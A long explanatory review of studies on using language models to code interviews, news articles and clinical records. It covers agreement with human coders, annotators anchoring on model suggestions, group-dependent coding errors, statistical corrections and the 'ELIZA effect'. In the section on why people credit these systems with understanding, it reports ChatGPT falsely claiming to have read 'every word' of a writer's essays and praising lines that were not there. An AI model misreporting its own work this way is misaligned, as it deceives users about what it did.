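The rerun shows that the first result depended a lot on how the researchers used the tool. It is weaker evidence that the new themes were good, since De Paoli personally matched them to the published ones, mostly by their labels. Several of the new themes, such as "Support Systems and Community", look like topic summaries. People make that mistake too, and when Braun and Clarke reviewed 20 health studies that used thematic analysis, they found that the most common problem was in how themes were created.

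Human analysts also have worse failings. De Paoli points out that Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues found fabricated quotations in some of the published human analyses. This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects AI because it makes mistakes, but it does not answer the open letter's first premise. The signatories said that a reflexive analysis needs a researcher who can examine their own part in it, not that human coding was accurate.

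Another reply is that a machine can make researchers more reflexive when its coding differs from theirs. *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* (Goh, 2026) describes a study of 371 transcripts of schoolchildren's discussions, in which an AI system agreed with expert analysts 96% of the time. In one case the system counted a child's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument, although the analysts had dismissed it, and they had to reconsider what they meant by reasoning. Goh adds that without AI the coding would have taken two research assistants most of an academic year.

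Goh runs a company that sells AI for qualitative research, so he has a financial interest in the answer. His example also comes from the measurement tradition, since he reports an agreement score and says the analysts had "wrongly" dismissed the anecdote. But the mechanism he describes would work in either tradition. For example, the researcher in the home-care study might return to the recording because "appreciation of home nurses" sounded wrong.

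The best reply is probably that researchers can use a model without delegating the analysis to it. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the signatories' concerns about meaning, bias and the environment, but argues that these concerns do not justify rejecting every use. She asks instead who has authority over the interpretation, and distinguishes AI-led analysis from human-led work that uses some AI. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, also favour critical use over a ban, although Karhu and colleagues note that Friese represents an AI start-up.

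*Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?* suggests that researchers could ask a model to read a passage through a rival theory, or to look for cases that contradict an emerging theme. They could also analyse part of the data alone and compare the result with the assisted version. It also points out that "generative AI" covers many models, including open ones that researchers can run on their own computers, which at least avoids sending interviews to a company.

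Given these suggestions, the fifth step of the letter's argument no longer follows from the fourth. A researcher who codes the carer's remark and then asks for a rival reading has done the work the signatories care about. The reply is much less persuasive when the model codes first, because the model's suggestions may change what the researcher notices afterwards. Karhu and colleagues also doubt that people learn as much from reading AI output as from working with the data directly.

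### A blind comparison of codes

Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025) test quality most directly, in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*. They used 15 interviews about the well-being of software engineers, which two researchers had already coded by hand. For 24 passages, four evaluators saw the human and machine codes side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the ones that better captured the meaning and answered the research question. For coding, the team used OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all of which newer models have since replaced.

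The evaluators chose the machine's codes 58 times out of 95 (61%). They praised these codes for being clear and specific, and sometimes for capturing metaphors and contradictions. They found some of the human codes too broad or repetitive, but thought others had more depth and broke up the participants' experiences less.

The 61% depends heavily on one evaluator, who preferred the machine in 20 of 23 choices. The other three together chose it 38 times out of 72, or 53%. All four were co-authors of the paper, although they took no part in designing the study or the prompts. The blinding may also have been imperfect, because the prompt asked for short labels built on verbs ending in "-ing", which an evaluator could learn to recognise.

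The evaluators then scored another 24 sets of machine codes from 1 to 4, using criteria based on Braun and Clarke's guidance. The codes scored highest for explaining why the passage mattered (3.21) and lowest for balancing surface and deeper meanings (2.59). The low score fits the common complaint that models miss deeper meanings, although the prompt specified semantic coding, so the models were partly following instructions.

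The researchers tested themes less strictly. They tried five combinations of models and sent only the most promising set of nine themes to three evaluators. "The Team as a Protective Sanctuary" scored 3 or 4 on every criterion, and it makes a point that nobody could have written before reading the interviews. The weakest theme, about organisational support and leadership, scored 1 for its central idea and overlapped with another theme. Nobody compared the nine with people's themes from the same interviews, so the study cannot show which were better.

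### Three readings of 317 newspaper articles

Van den Berkmortel, Westra and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Nurse Sentiment in a Dutch Regional Newspaper During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, compared themes from human and machine analysis. Two researchers and two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each analysed 317 articles from 2020 to 2023, about 276,000 words in all. The model analyses date from October and November 2025.

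All three analyses began with praise for nurses as heroes and moved on to exhaustion and conflict. The researchers' first theme also included improvements in nurses' working conditions, which neither model had coded. The researchers and Gemini ended with a new crisis of staff shortages, while GPT-5 ended with a "new normal" in which the newspaper paid less attention to the pandemic. Both are possible readings of the same articles, but GPT-5's is mostly about the newspaper, and a health service planning its workforce would learn more from the other.

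In the second part, the researchers and the models applied the researchers' codebook to 31 of the articles. In a trial run, GPT-5 skipped whole articles, altered sentences, and applied a code about support for nurses to passages about the hospitality sector. The team then tightened the codebook and gave the models one article at a time. In the final round, alpha was 0.703 between the two researchers, 0.487 between GPT-5 and the main researcher, and 0.507 between Gemini and the main researcher.

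| Code | Researcher | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses are (emotionally) exhausted | 16 | 38 | 27 |
| Better internal conditions | 11 | 28 | 29 |
| Problem-solving | 25 | 20 | 23 |
| All ten codes | 138 | 181 | 183 |

Van den Berkmortel and colleagues suggest that the models coded an idea wherever it appeared, while people coded it only where it mattered. The totals fit that explanation, but the code "problem-solving" does not, since both models used it less often than the researcher did.

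The comparison was also harder on the models than it looks. The two researchers had written the codebook together and spent the first phase settling disagreements about what its codes meant. The models had only the written version, so some of the gap may reflect knowledge the researchers never wrote down. Coders also chose which passages to code, and the software calculated alpha from the overlap between their selections. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about where a passage starts or whether it needs a code. For this reason, *Practical Strategies* recommends marking the passages in advance.

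Karhu and colleagues think AI suits small-q research, and that such a study could even do without human coders if several models agreed closely enough. But in the table, GPT-5 and Gemini used "better internal conditions" 28 and 29 times, against the researcher's 11. Comparing only the models' totals would have shown nothing odd, because models can share a tendency that only a comparison with something outside them will reveal.

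### What a preference leaves open

When experts prefer a machine's code, their preference shows that the label reads well beside the passage and seems useful for the research question. The preference in the blind comparison is meaningful because the competing labels came from experienced researchers. A team with forty interviews to code could reasonably want such labels as a starting point.

But the evaluators judged only labels for selected passages. Their choices don't show what either side failed to code elsewhere, or whether the preferred codes would have led to better findings. A researcher might write a clumsy label such as "waiting??" next to the carer's remark. Evaluators would prefer "appreciation of home nurses", but the clumsy label might still lead the researcher back to the morning of the fall, and from there to the study's main theme.

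Martinez Montes and colleagues themselves warn that polished wording can influence judgements of quality even when the interpretation is shallow. They propose a better test, in which one team analyses new data without a model and another analyses the same data with a model's help. Researchers could then compare the findings and the passages each team overlooked. For reflexive work, they would also have to ask both teams how they reached their themes, because a team that had merely accepted the model's themes would struggle to explain them.

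## How suggested codes change researchers' labels and findings

The evaluators in the blind comparison chose between finished codes, but a researcher who works with a model often sees its suggestion before settling on a code, and may choose differently as a result. If the study then counts its codes, the findings change too.

### An experiment with 410 annotators

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara ran the most direct test in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). They hired 410 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. The main material was 200 quotes from group discussions in New York in 2022 about COVID-19 vaccination and community support. Community workers had written the codebook of 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

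One group saw no suggestions. The others saw labels from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a plain list of "suggested tags", the same list marked as coming from AI, or labels already highlighted on the answer form. The researchers also tried suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, and repeated part of the experiment with quotes from Boston and a different codebook. The experiments produced over 7,000 annotations in all, though both models are now old.

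| New York quotes | Average time per quote | GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | GPT-4's labels that all five also chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 54 seconds | 40% | 8% |
| With GPT-4's suggestions | 66 to 79 seconds | 81% to 87% | 28% to 38% |

People who saw the suggestions took longer, possibly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. They reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they failed simple test questions about as often as everyone else. Marking the suggestions as AI-generated made little difference to how helpful people found them. People most often agreed unanimously with GPT-4's labels when those labels were already highlighted.

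The suggestions also changed the ranking of three personal motives for getting vaccinated. Without them, the label "basing decisions on data" applied to four quotes and was the rarest of the three. With the plain list, it applied to 19 quotes and tied for second place. A health department that relied on the second count might have spent its money on publishing statistics.

The experiment shows that GPT-4's suggestions moved annotators' labels a long way towards the model's, but it doesn't show whether the annotators over-relied on them. Nobody had established the right answer for each quote, so we can't tell whether the new labels were worse. Agreement among people working without suggestions was low to moderate, so they may have overlooked labels that the list would have brought to mind.

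### Scoring a model against its own suggestions

The shift causes a clearer problem when researchers use the labels to test the model. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. The same GPT-4 labels averaged 0.47 when compared with the labels of people who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 when compared with the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

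If researchers treat the labels people accepted from a model as the truth, then measuring the model's accuracy against those labels is circular. Two coders who see the same suggestion will also agree more often, and their alpha, a measure of that agreement, will rise even if the suggestion was wrong.

The remedy is to have the people who make the answer key work without seeing the model's codes. Published methods do not always make clear whether they did. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026), a study of how teachers build and test chatbots, a model applied 29 codes to 17,407 messages and other material, and one person verified a 10% sample. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, as alpha does, ranged from 0.71 to 0.89. These figures are good if the checker coded the sample independently, but some of the agreement may come from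 accepting the model's codes if the checker was looking at them.

### What studies of researchers add

The crowdworkers were probably easier to sway than researchers would be, because they had never met the people in the discussions and had no findings of their own to defend. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge this and say experts might reject suggestions more confidently. But they also cite an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which analysts listed topics in texts. Analysts who saw a model's list anchored on it and produced different topics from analysts who did not see one.

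Most other studies record what researchers think of the tools. Schroeder, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 qualitative researchers, 16 of them PhD students, in mid-2024 for *Large Language Models in Qualitative Research*. Fourteen were already exploring language models for collecting or analysing data, and trying to speed up coding was among the most common uses. Kirsten, Borgert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 researchers for *From Assistance to Autonomy*, who were open to help from AI but worried about its quality and about their own autonomy. Interviews cannot show whether such worry makes people more careful.

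In *Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models*, Ngo, Nguyen Van and colleagues (2026) observed four researchers who coded a five-page interview by hand and then spent an hour coding it again with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that runs on an ordinary computer. The participants found the model acceptable for pulling out excerpts but trusted its labels less. One noticed that it had found eight excerpts and then assigned codes to ten. Another complained that it would pick out a speaker's opening claim but leave out the example that illustrated it later.

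A careful reviewer should catch errors like these, but all four had just coded the interview themselves, so they knew it well and had their own codes to compare with the model's. A researcher who starts from the model's codes has neither advantage. The study also did not measure whether anyone's codes changed.

Independent coding can also reveal what the model left out. In *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), researchers used models, including Claude 3 Sonnet in the first phase, to help build a codebook from teachers' conversations with an AI system. Three trained coders with experience in education then applied it to 2,560 new messages and added five codes that the earlier phases had missed. The final codebook had 72 codes. The coders may have missed others because they started with a codebook that a model had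 helped write.

*From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (2026) describes a workable compromise. A model proposed the initial codes, and a researcher then went through the interviews line by line, removing codes that did not fit and adding missing ones. A second researcher checked the final codes against the text. This is much better than just reading through a list of suggestions, but it saves less time. The suggestions could also still have affected what both researchers noticed.

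### From a wrong code to a false finding

In a study that compares groups, a few wrong codes can create a false difference, though they may not matter much in a study that quotes individual patients.

Suppose a team has interviewed 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals, A and B, and wants to know how many felt rushed. A model marks each interview as containing that theme or not. The share it marks depends on three quantities:

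- *p* is the true share of interviews that contain the theme.
- Sensitivity is the share of interviews with the theme that the model marks.
- Specificity is the share of interviews without the theme that the model correctly leaves unmarked. The rest are false positives, so the false-positive rate is 1 − specificity.

Observed share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The first term of the sum gives the correct marks and the second the false ones. Suppose 20% of patients at each hospital felt rushed and sensitivity is 0.9 at both. The false-positive rate is 5% at hospital A but 15% at hospital B, perhaps because patients at B talk more about buses and parking meters and the model wrongly codes this as feeling rushed by staff.

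| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with the theme | 200 | 200 |
| Correctly marked | 180 | 180 |
| Interviews without the theme | 800 | 800 |
| Wrongly marked | 40 | 120 |
| Observed share | 22% | 30% |

The team would report that patients at B were eight percentage points more likely to feel rushed, when there is no difference. A standard significance test would not reveal the error, because the 95% margin of error on that difference is only about four points. Interviewing more patients would make the problem worse by narrowing the margin around a wrong number.

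The usual quality checks would not reveal the problem either. Across both hospitals, the model codes 90% of interviews correctly, and its kappa against perfect human coding would be 0.72, which many researchers would accept. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also warns that errors in labels can bias the statistics calculated from them, however accurate the labels appear.

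If the false-positive rate were 5% at both hospitals, the model would mark 22% of interviews at each. This would slightly overstate the true share but correctly show no difference between the hospitals. Equal error rates still shrink real differences. If the true shares were 20% and 30%, the model would mark 22% and 30.5%. The team saw almost exactly these figures when there was no real difference, so they cannot tell from the model's codes alone whether the hospitals differ.

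To find out, they need people to code some of the interviews. Suppose they pick 100 at random from each hospital, and the coders do not see the model's marks. If the samples mirror the whole, the coders find the theme in 20 interviews from each. The model marked 18 of those 20 at both hospitals, and also marked four of the other 80 at A and 12 of the other 80 at B. The team now has both error rates for each hospital and can rearrange the formula:

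*p* = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For A this gives 0.17 ÷ 0.85, and for B it gives 0.15 ÷ 0.75. Both equal 0.20, the true share.

The team has to estimate the error rates separately for each hospital. If they pooled the two samples, they would get a specificity of 0.9 for both hospitals, and the formula would return 15% for A and 25% for B, widening the false difference from eight points to ten.

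### Errors that depend on who is speaking

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) uses 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their children. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of them. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 detailed instructions and worked examples for 19 codes, then compared the results with the sociologists' coding.

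The models applied most codes too often, and they overused some codes much more than others. Secular aspirations appeared about 1.2 times as often as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about three times as often in GPT-3.5's. Anyone relying on the model would have greatly underestimated how much religion mattered to these parents.

For many codes, the errors also depended on traits of the interviewee, such as refugee status, sex or education. The sociologists' codes showed that refugees were more likely than hosts to express low educational ambitions for their children. GPT-3.5's codes did not show this and suggested instead that parents had lower ambitions when their eldest child was a boy, which the sociologists' codes gave no evidence of. GPT-3.5's codes were still right 91% of the time, but most codes were rare, so a model could score well mainly by leaving passages unmarked.

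Ashwin and colleagues recommend training a small model on the experts' codes instead. Their model was right 97% of the time, and its errors were related to interviewees' traits for only one of the 19 codes. They developed the method, so they had an interest in its success. The language models also worked from machine translations into English, which may have added errors.

Ashwin and colleagues published the paper in a journal issue dated August 2026, three years after the first version, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are now several generations old. A current model would very likely make fewer errors, but a higher accuracy score would not show whether those errors still depended on who was speaking.

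### A one-in-three risk of a wrong conclusion

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model's codes change a study's conclusion. The title alludes to "p-hacking", which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. The paper's term covers honest mistakes as well as deliberate ones.

Researchers had 18 models do 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, which produced 13 million labels. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, for example that the manifestos of Britain's Conservative Party contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour's. They tested each hypothesis once with human labels and again with a model's labels, and checked whether the conclusion changed.

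| Source of labels | Found a difference that the human labels did not show | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns, which gives equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and those where they did not. For the best models, the risk was a little under one in three. It varied by task, from about 5% for recognising humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology.

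More accurate models led to fewer wrong conclusions, but in one task a model with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Prompt style accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion. Close agreement among human coders on a task did not lower the risk. The risk was highest for results near the usual threshold of statistical significance, where it approached 70%.

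A dishonest researcher could easily get a significant result by trying different models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, this was still possible for about 70% of these hypotheses. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt before they begin, and report every combination they tried.

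The one-in-three figure is good evidence that the problem is common, but it does not mean that a third of published findings based on model codes are wrong. Results just inside and just outside the threshold count as opposite conclusions, even if the estimates are almost the same, and a second team of human coders would probably have reversed some of these results too. The researchers' own checks suggest that this uncertainty does not change the overall risk much. About half the hypotheses also came from splitting texts by keyword, which is not how most researchers choose their questions.

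### Newer models

The best models in that test were from the GPT-4o generation, and the test does not appear to have been directly replicated with 2026 models. The closest newer study, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), is more encouraging. It gave three PhD students and 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the same codebooks for coding tasks from 14 political science studies.

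On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha with them of 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the students' alpha fell to 0.28, and the same models' alpha with them was 0.29 to 0.44. Models and people also tended to disagree about the same texts. When the researchers clarified one vague codebook, agreement between the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to that level.

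This is a fair reply to anyone who counts every disagreement with a human as the model's mistake. But the students wrote the study themselves and had no training or practice on the tasks, so a trained team would probably have set a higher standard. The study also measured agreement, not the conclusions drawn from the labels. In the hospital example, a kappa of 0.72 was compatible with a false difference of eight points, so a model can agree with humans as well as they agree with each other and still distort a comparison between groups.

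Baumann and colleagues removed texts whose human labellers had disagreed. The models' labels still led to wrong conclusions, so ambiguous texts cannot explain all of the results.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several models and having people review the texts on which the models disagree. This takes little work and helps researchers find unclear passages and improve a codebook, but it will miss errors that all the models share, so agreement between models is an unreliable sign that a code is right. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (Kim and Mitchell, 2026), coding by pairs of AI agents was more accurate when they argued intensely and did not reach agreement.

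### Correcting the result with human codes

Statisticians have developed general versions of the correction in the hospital example. Two of the best known are design-based supervised learning, by Egami and colleagues, and prediction-powered inference, by Angelopoulos and colleagues. The basic idea is that the model codes everything, people code a random sample, and the differences between them in the sample are used to correct the total. For a simple share, each interview gets a corrected code:

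Corrected code = *M* + (*S* ÷ *π*) × (*H* − *M*)

*M* is the model's code and *H* is the human's, each 1 if the theme is present and 0 if not. *S* is 1 if a person coded the interview and 0 otherwise, and *π* is the probability that the interview was chosen for human coding. The average of the corrected codes is the estimated share.

At hospital B, the model marked 300 of the 1,000 interviews. People coded one in ten interviews, so *π* is 0.1 and each correction counts ten times. They removed 12 false marks and added two that the model had missed. The net change of −10 counts as −100, which leaves 200 interviews, or 20%. At hospital A, they removed four marks and added two, so the total falls from 220 to 200.

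The method works even if the model's errors follow a pattern, and researchers don't need to know what it is. A bad model makes the corrected result less precise but does not bias it. The method's main drawback is lower precision, as the estimated difference between the hospitals shows.

| Method | Estimated difference | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model codes alone | 8 points | about ±4 |
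| Human sample alone | 0 points | about ±11 |
| Model codes corrected with the human sample | 0 points | about ±9 |

The corrected estimate is right, and a little more precise than an estimate from the human sample alone. But the team would miss a real difference of eight points more than half the time.

Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off on a large scale. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones left the false-positive rate at 30% or more. A related method, confidence-driven inference, lowered it to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it considerably. However, the corrections raised the rate of missed or reversed differences by up to 60 percentage points. On average, analysing 1,000 human labels alone worked best, but it still gave a wrong conclusion about 20% of the time.

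Most of the findings lost to the corrections were never secure. The uncorrected analysis finds more real differences partly because it treats the model's labels as error-free. A researcher who wants to announce a new effect should accept the wider margin of error that comes with the corrections, but one who is screening for ideas to test later may reasonably prefer the uncorrected codes.

The corrections also depend on how people choose and code the sample. Every interview must have a known chance of selection, so researchers cannot just check the ones that look odd. The human codes must also be right, and the New York experiment suggests how seeing the model's codes could make them wrong. Suppose the coders in the hospital study see the model's marks and accept three quarters of the false ones, but still add those it missed. The corrected shares would be 23% for A and 29% for B. Most of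 the false difference would remain, even though the researchers could report that they had corrected for the model's errors.

Some passages have no single right code, so Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. If 150 of 1,000 interviews clearly contain a theme and another 100 could be read either way, the share lies between 15% and 25%. None of this arithmetic applies to a reflexive analysis, where a code is an interpretation and there is no true share to recover. It is also of little use in a study with forty interviews, because a researcher can code all of them by hand.

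### Diagnoses and safety reports

Hospitals face the same problem when a model extracts diagnoses or incidents from their records. The published results look good. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a review of AI in hospital administration, describes a study in which a model abstracted data for quality reports and agreed with manual review 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. Four of the ten disagreements were the human reviewers' mistakes. In another study, a model classified 9,357 safety reports with high agreement, though the hospital was not yet using it in practice.

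Many of the events that hospitals care about are rare, so false positives can outnumber the real cases a model finds. Suppose 2% of 10,000 safety reports describe a fall with a serious injury, and a model has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95. It finds 180 of the 200 real cases and wrongly flags 490 other reports. The model classifies about 95% of the reports correctly, but the hospital would report a rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true figure.

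This does little harm if a nurse reads every flagged report before anyone counts it. But checking only the flagged reports won't reveal the 20 serious falls that the model missed. To estimate how many it missed, someone also has to read a random sample of the unflagged reports. The sample must be large, because only about one in 470 unflagged reports is a missed case.

Comparisons over time are even riskier. If a clinic starts using an AI scribe, its notes may mention more conditions that the doctor considered and ruled out. A model that sometimes codes "no sign of pneumonia" as pneumonia would then record more cases, and a disease registry may show a false outbreak starting when the clinic adopted the scribe. The clinic would need human-coded samples from before and after the change, because the model's error rate would differ between the two periods.

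Quality scores can shift in the same way. Wang and Wang describe a randomised trial in which AI-assisted abstraction and feedback raised compliance with a US standard for sepsis care from 70.1% to 82.9%, with no detectable change in deaths within 30 days. Either better care or more complete abstraction of the same care can produce such a rise. Researchers can separate these effects only if they abstract both groups' records in the same way.

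Even a perfect human-coded sample can't correct errors that are already in the chart. If a scribe has recorded a tentative diagnosis as definite, the model and the human abstractor will both code it as definite, so comparing their codes won't reveal the error. To find it, researchers would need the recording of the consultation, which the hospital may not have kept.

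## Why people credit these systems with understanding

People may accept a model's summaries and codes too readily because they think the model understood the material. This habit is older than language models. Between 1964 and 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program that imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversation. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains that the program looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence according to a rule and built a reply from the pieces. Such a rule could turn "I am worried about my knee" into "How long have you been worried about your knee?" without any information about knees.

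People confided in Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA and wanted privacy to do so, as IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts. Weizenbaum hoped that readers would judge the program differently once they knew how it worked. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later wrote of the "ELIZA effect", which Stone and Stojnić (2026) describe in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* as the tendency to credit a system that uses ordinary language with much more complicated abilities than it has.

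Unlike ELIZA, today's models learn patterns from huge amounts of text and from people's ratings of replies, and they can condense a long chart into an accurate page. People who thought ELIZA understood them were wrong, but a reader who credits a current model with some grasp of a chart may be partly right. This makes it harder to notice when a reader credits the model with too much understanding.

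Current systems can also encourage the mistake by how they describe themselves. Stone and Stojnić discuss a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. When she asked whether it was actually reading them, ChatGPT replied that it had read "every word", although it had not retrieved the text. It also praised lines that were not in her essay.

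### Four separate claims

Suppose a GP reads a machine-written summary about the woman with the painful knee. It is easy to run together four claims:

- The summary is accurate.
- The system understands the patient.
- The GP believes that the system understands the patient.
- The GP believes that she herself now understands the patient.

Whether a summary is accurate, whether the system understands the case, and whether the reader feels she knows the patient are separate questions. Stone and Stojnić argue that a chatbot's sentence can have its ordinary meaning, and be true, even if the chatbot has no mind or intentions. A system that did understand the case could still get a dose wrong. A GP may regard the software as a mere text predictor and yet feel, after reading one tidy page, that she knows the patient well.

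Scholars disagree about whether models understand anything. Cruz (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, says that models cannot think, because thinking requires logical consistency and their output often lacks it. This reason is doubtful, since people contradict themselves too and current models can sustain long chains of consistent reasoning. Knowing whether a model understands would not help a GP determine whether its summary lists the right tablets. Her beliefs about the system matter more for over-reliance, because they may affect how carefully she checks.

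### Who follows a model's advice

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults in July and August 2024 to rate, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of consciousness and of 20 other mental states. Ten of the 20 concerned intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten concerned experience, such as guilt and happiness.

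The participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the current participants were on their own.

On average, people gave ChatGPT 59 points for intelligence and 12 for experience. When ChatGPT's advice contradicted their answer, they switched 58% of the time. Switching was about three percentage points more common for each extra ten points of intelligence people attributed to ChatGPT, and slightly less common among those who attributed more experience to it. There was strong evidence against a link between believing ChatGPT is conscious and taking more of its advice, although people who held that belief more strongly said they trusted it more.

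When clinicians read a draft, believing that the software is intelligent is probably more of a concern than believing that it has feelings. But the study found only a correlation. People who already trusted ChatGPT may have rated it as more intelligent for that reason, or familiarity with technology may have raised both their trust and their ratings.

Participants who received more accurate advice were no more likely to follow it. They had little chance to learn how accurate it was, because the task did not reveal the right answers. But doctors also rarely find out which of the draft notes they signed were wrong.

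### Changing what people believe

An experiment that changes people's beliefs at random can show more about cause. Chen, Kim and colleagues ran one in November 2024 with 470 US adults who had no special knowledge of AI (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 2026). Some watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the rest watched no video. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how fully models possessed each of 40 mental capacities.

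The companion video raised the average rating for cognitive capacities, such as remembering and reasoning, to 5.00, compared with 4.47 in the other groups. It raised the rating for emotional capacities from 1.62 to 2.15. The machine and tool videos did not change these beliefs.

In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with access to replies that the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o and presented as coming from a fictitious system. Half of the replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. The companion video again raised the ratings, but it had no detectable effect on reliance. Participants gave the same answer as the system 76.6% of the time after the companion video, 74.4% after the tool video, 75.1% after the machine video and 75.8% after no video.

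People who attributed more cognitive capacity to models agreed with the system more often, which fits Colombatto and colleagues' result for intelligence. There was no evidence that attributed emotional capacity predicted agreement, whereas Colombatto and colleagues found that people who attributed more experience took slightly less advice. The link with cognitive capacity is compatible with the null result for the videos. Even if the correlation were entirely causal, the half-point rise from the companion video would increase agreement by only about 1.5 percentage points, far too little for this experiment to detect. A short video may be too weak to test whether attributing cognitive capacity increases agreement, but the result suggests that modest changes in how people talk about AI will not change their reliance on it much.

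Viewers of the machine video also agreed with self-contradictory replies less often, 57% of the time against an average of 62% across all groups. Participants could find the problem in these replies just by reading them, so the video may have made its viewers more alert. In the first study, the video had not lowered viewers' opinion of what models can do, so a lower opinion probably doesn't explain the extra caution.

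Other attempts to change beliefs had mixed results. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025), 529 people were given news stories that described models in either human or computational terms, and the wording had no effect on the mental capacities they ascribed to the models. In an earlier experiment, *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn et al., 2023), people talked to the same chatbot after hearing that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. Those who perceived a caring motive found the chatbot more trustworthy and empathetic, and thought it performed better. The effect was stronger with a more sophisticated model.

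That experiment shows that the way a system is introduced can influence how people experience it, which matters to a hospital deciding whether to call a scribe an "assistant". But it measured people's impressions, not whether they caught mistakes. Self-reported trust is a poor substitute for measuring that, because what people said in Colombatto and colleagues' study contrasted with what they did.

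### From attributed understanding to less checking

Many warnings about fluent AI text assume that attributed understanding causes over-reliance. Written out in full, the argument has four steps, with uneven support.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The draft reads as if someone who grasped the case wrote it, so the reader credits the system with understanding. | Fairly good. People ascribe mental states to systems that produce language, and an experiment raised these ratings. |
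| The reader infers that the system chose carefully what to include. | Indirect. People defer more to those who seem to understand a subject deeply. |
| The reader therefore checks the source less. | Mostly correlation. Attributed intelligence goes with taking advice, but an experiment that raised it did not measurably raise reliance. |
| Errors that a check would have found stay in the document. | Good evidence that reviewers miss errors, but none that attributed understanding is the reason. |

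*The Embodied Hijack*, a review of how people respond to AI, reports that users ascribe beliefs and intentions even to systems they acknowledge have none. Telling clinicians that "it only predicts text" may therefore achieve little. The evidence about deference to these systems comes from experiments cited in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024).

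The inference that a summary's contents were carefully selected matters most when something is left out. If a summary doesn't mention allergies, a GP who assumes that whoever wrote it understood the case will conclude that there are none worth mentioning. None of the experiments above tested this, because they all used single answers or conversations instead of summaries of a longer record.

People can also over-rely on a system simply because it is usually right and checking it takes effort. Both were true of the monitoring aid in Skitka's experiment, and students followed most of its wrong instructions, though nobody would suppose it understood anything. Both are also true for a busy doctor with a good AI scribe, so she could miss just as many errors while thinking of it as only a typing tool. Crediting a system with understanding is at most one cause of over-reliance among several.

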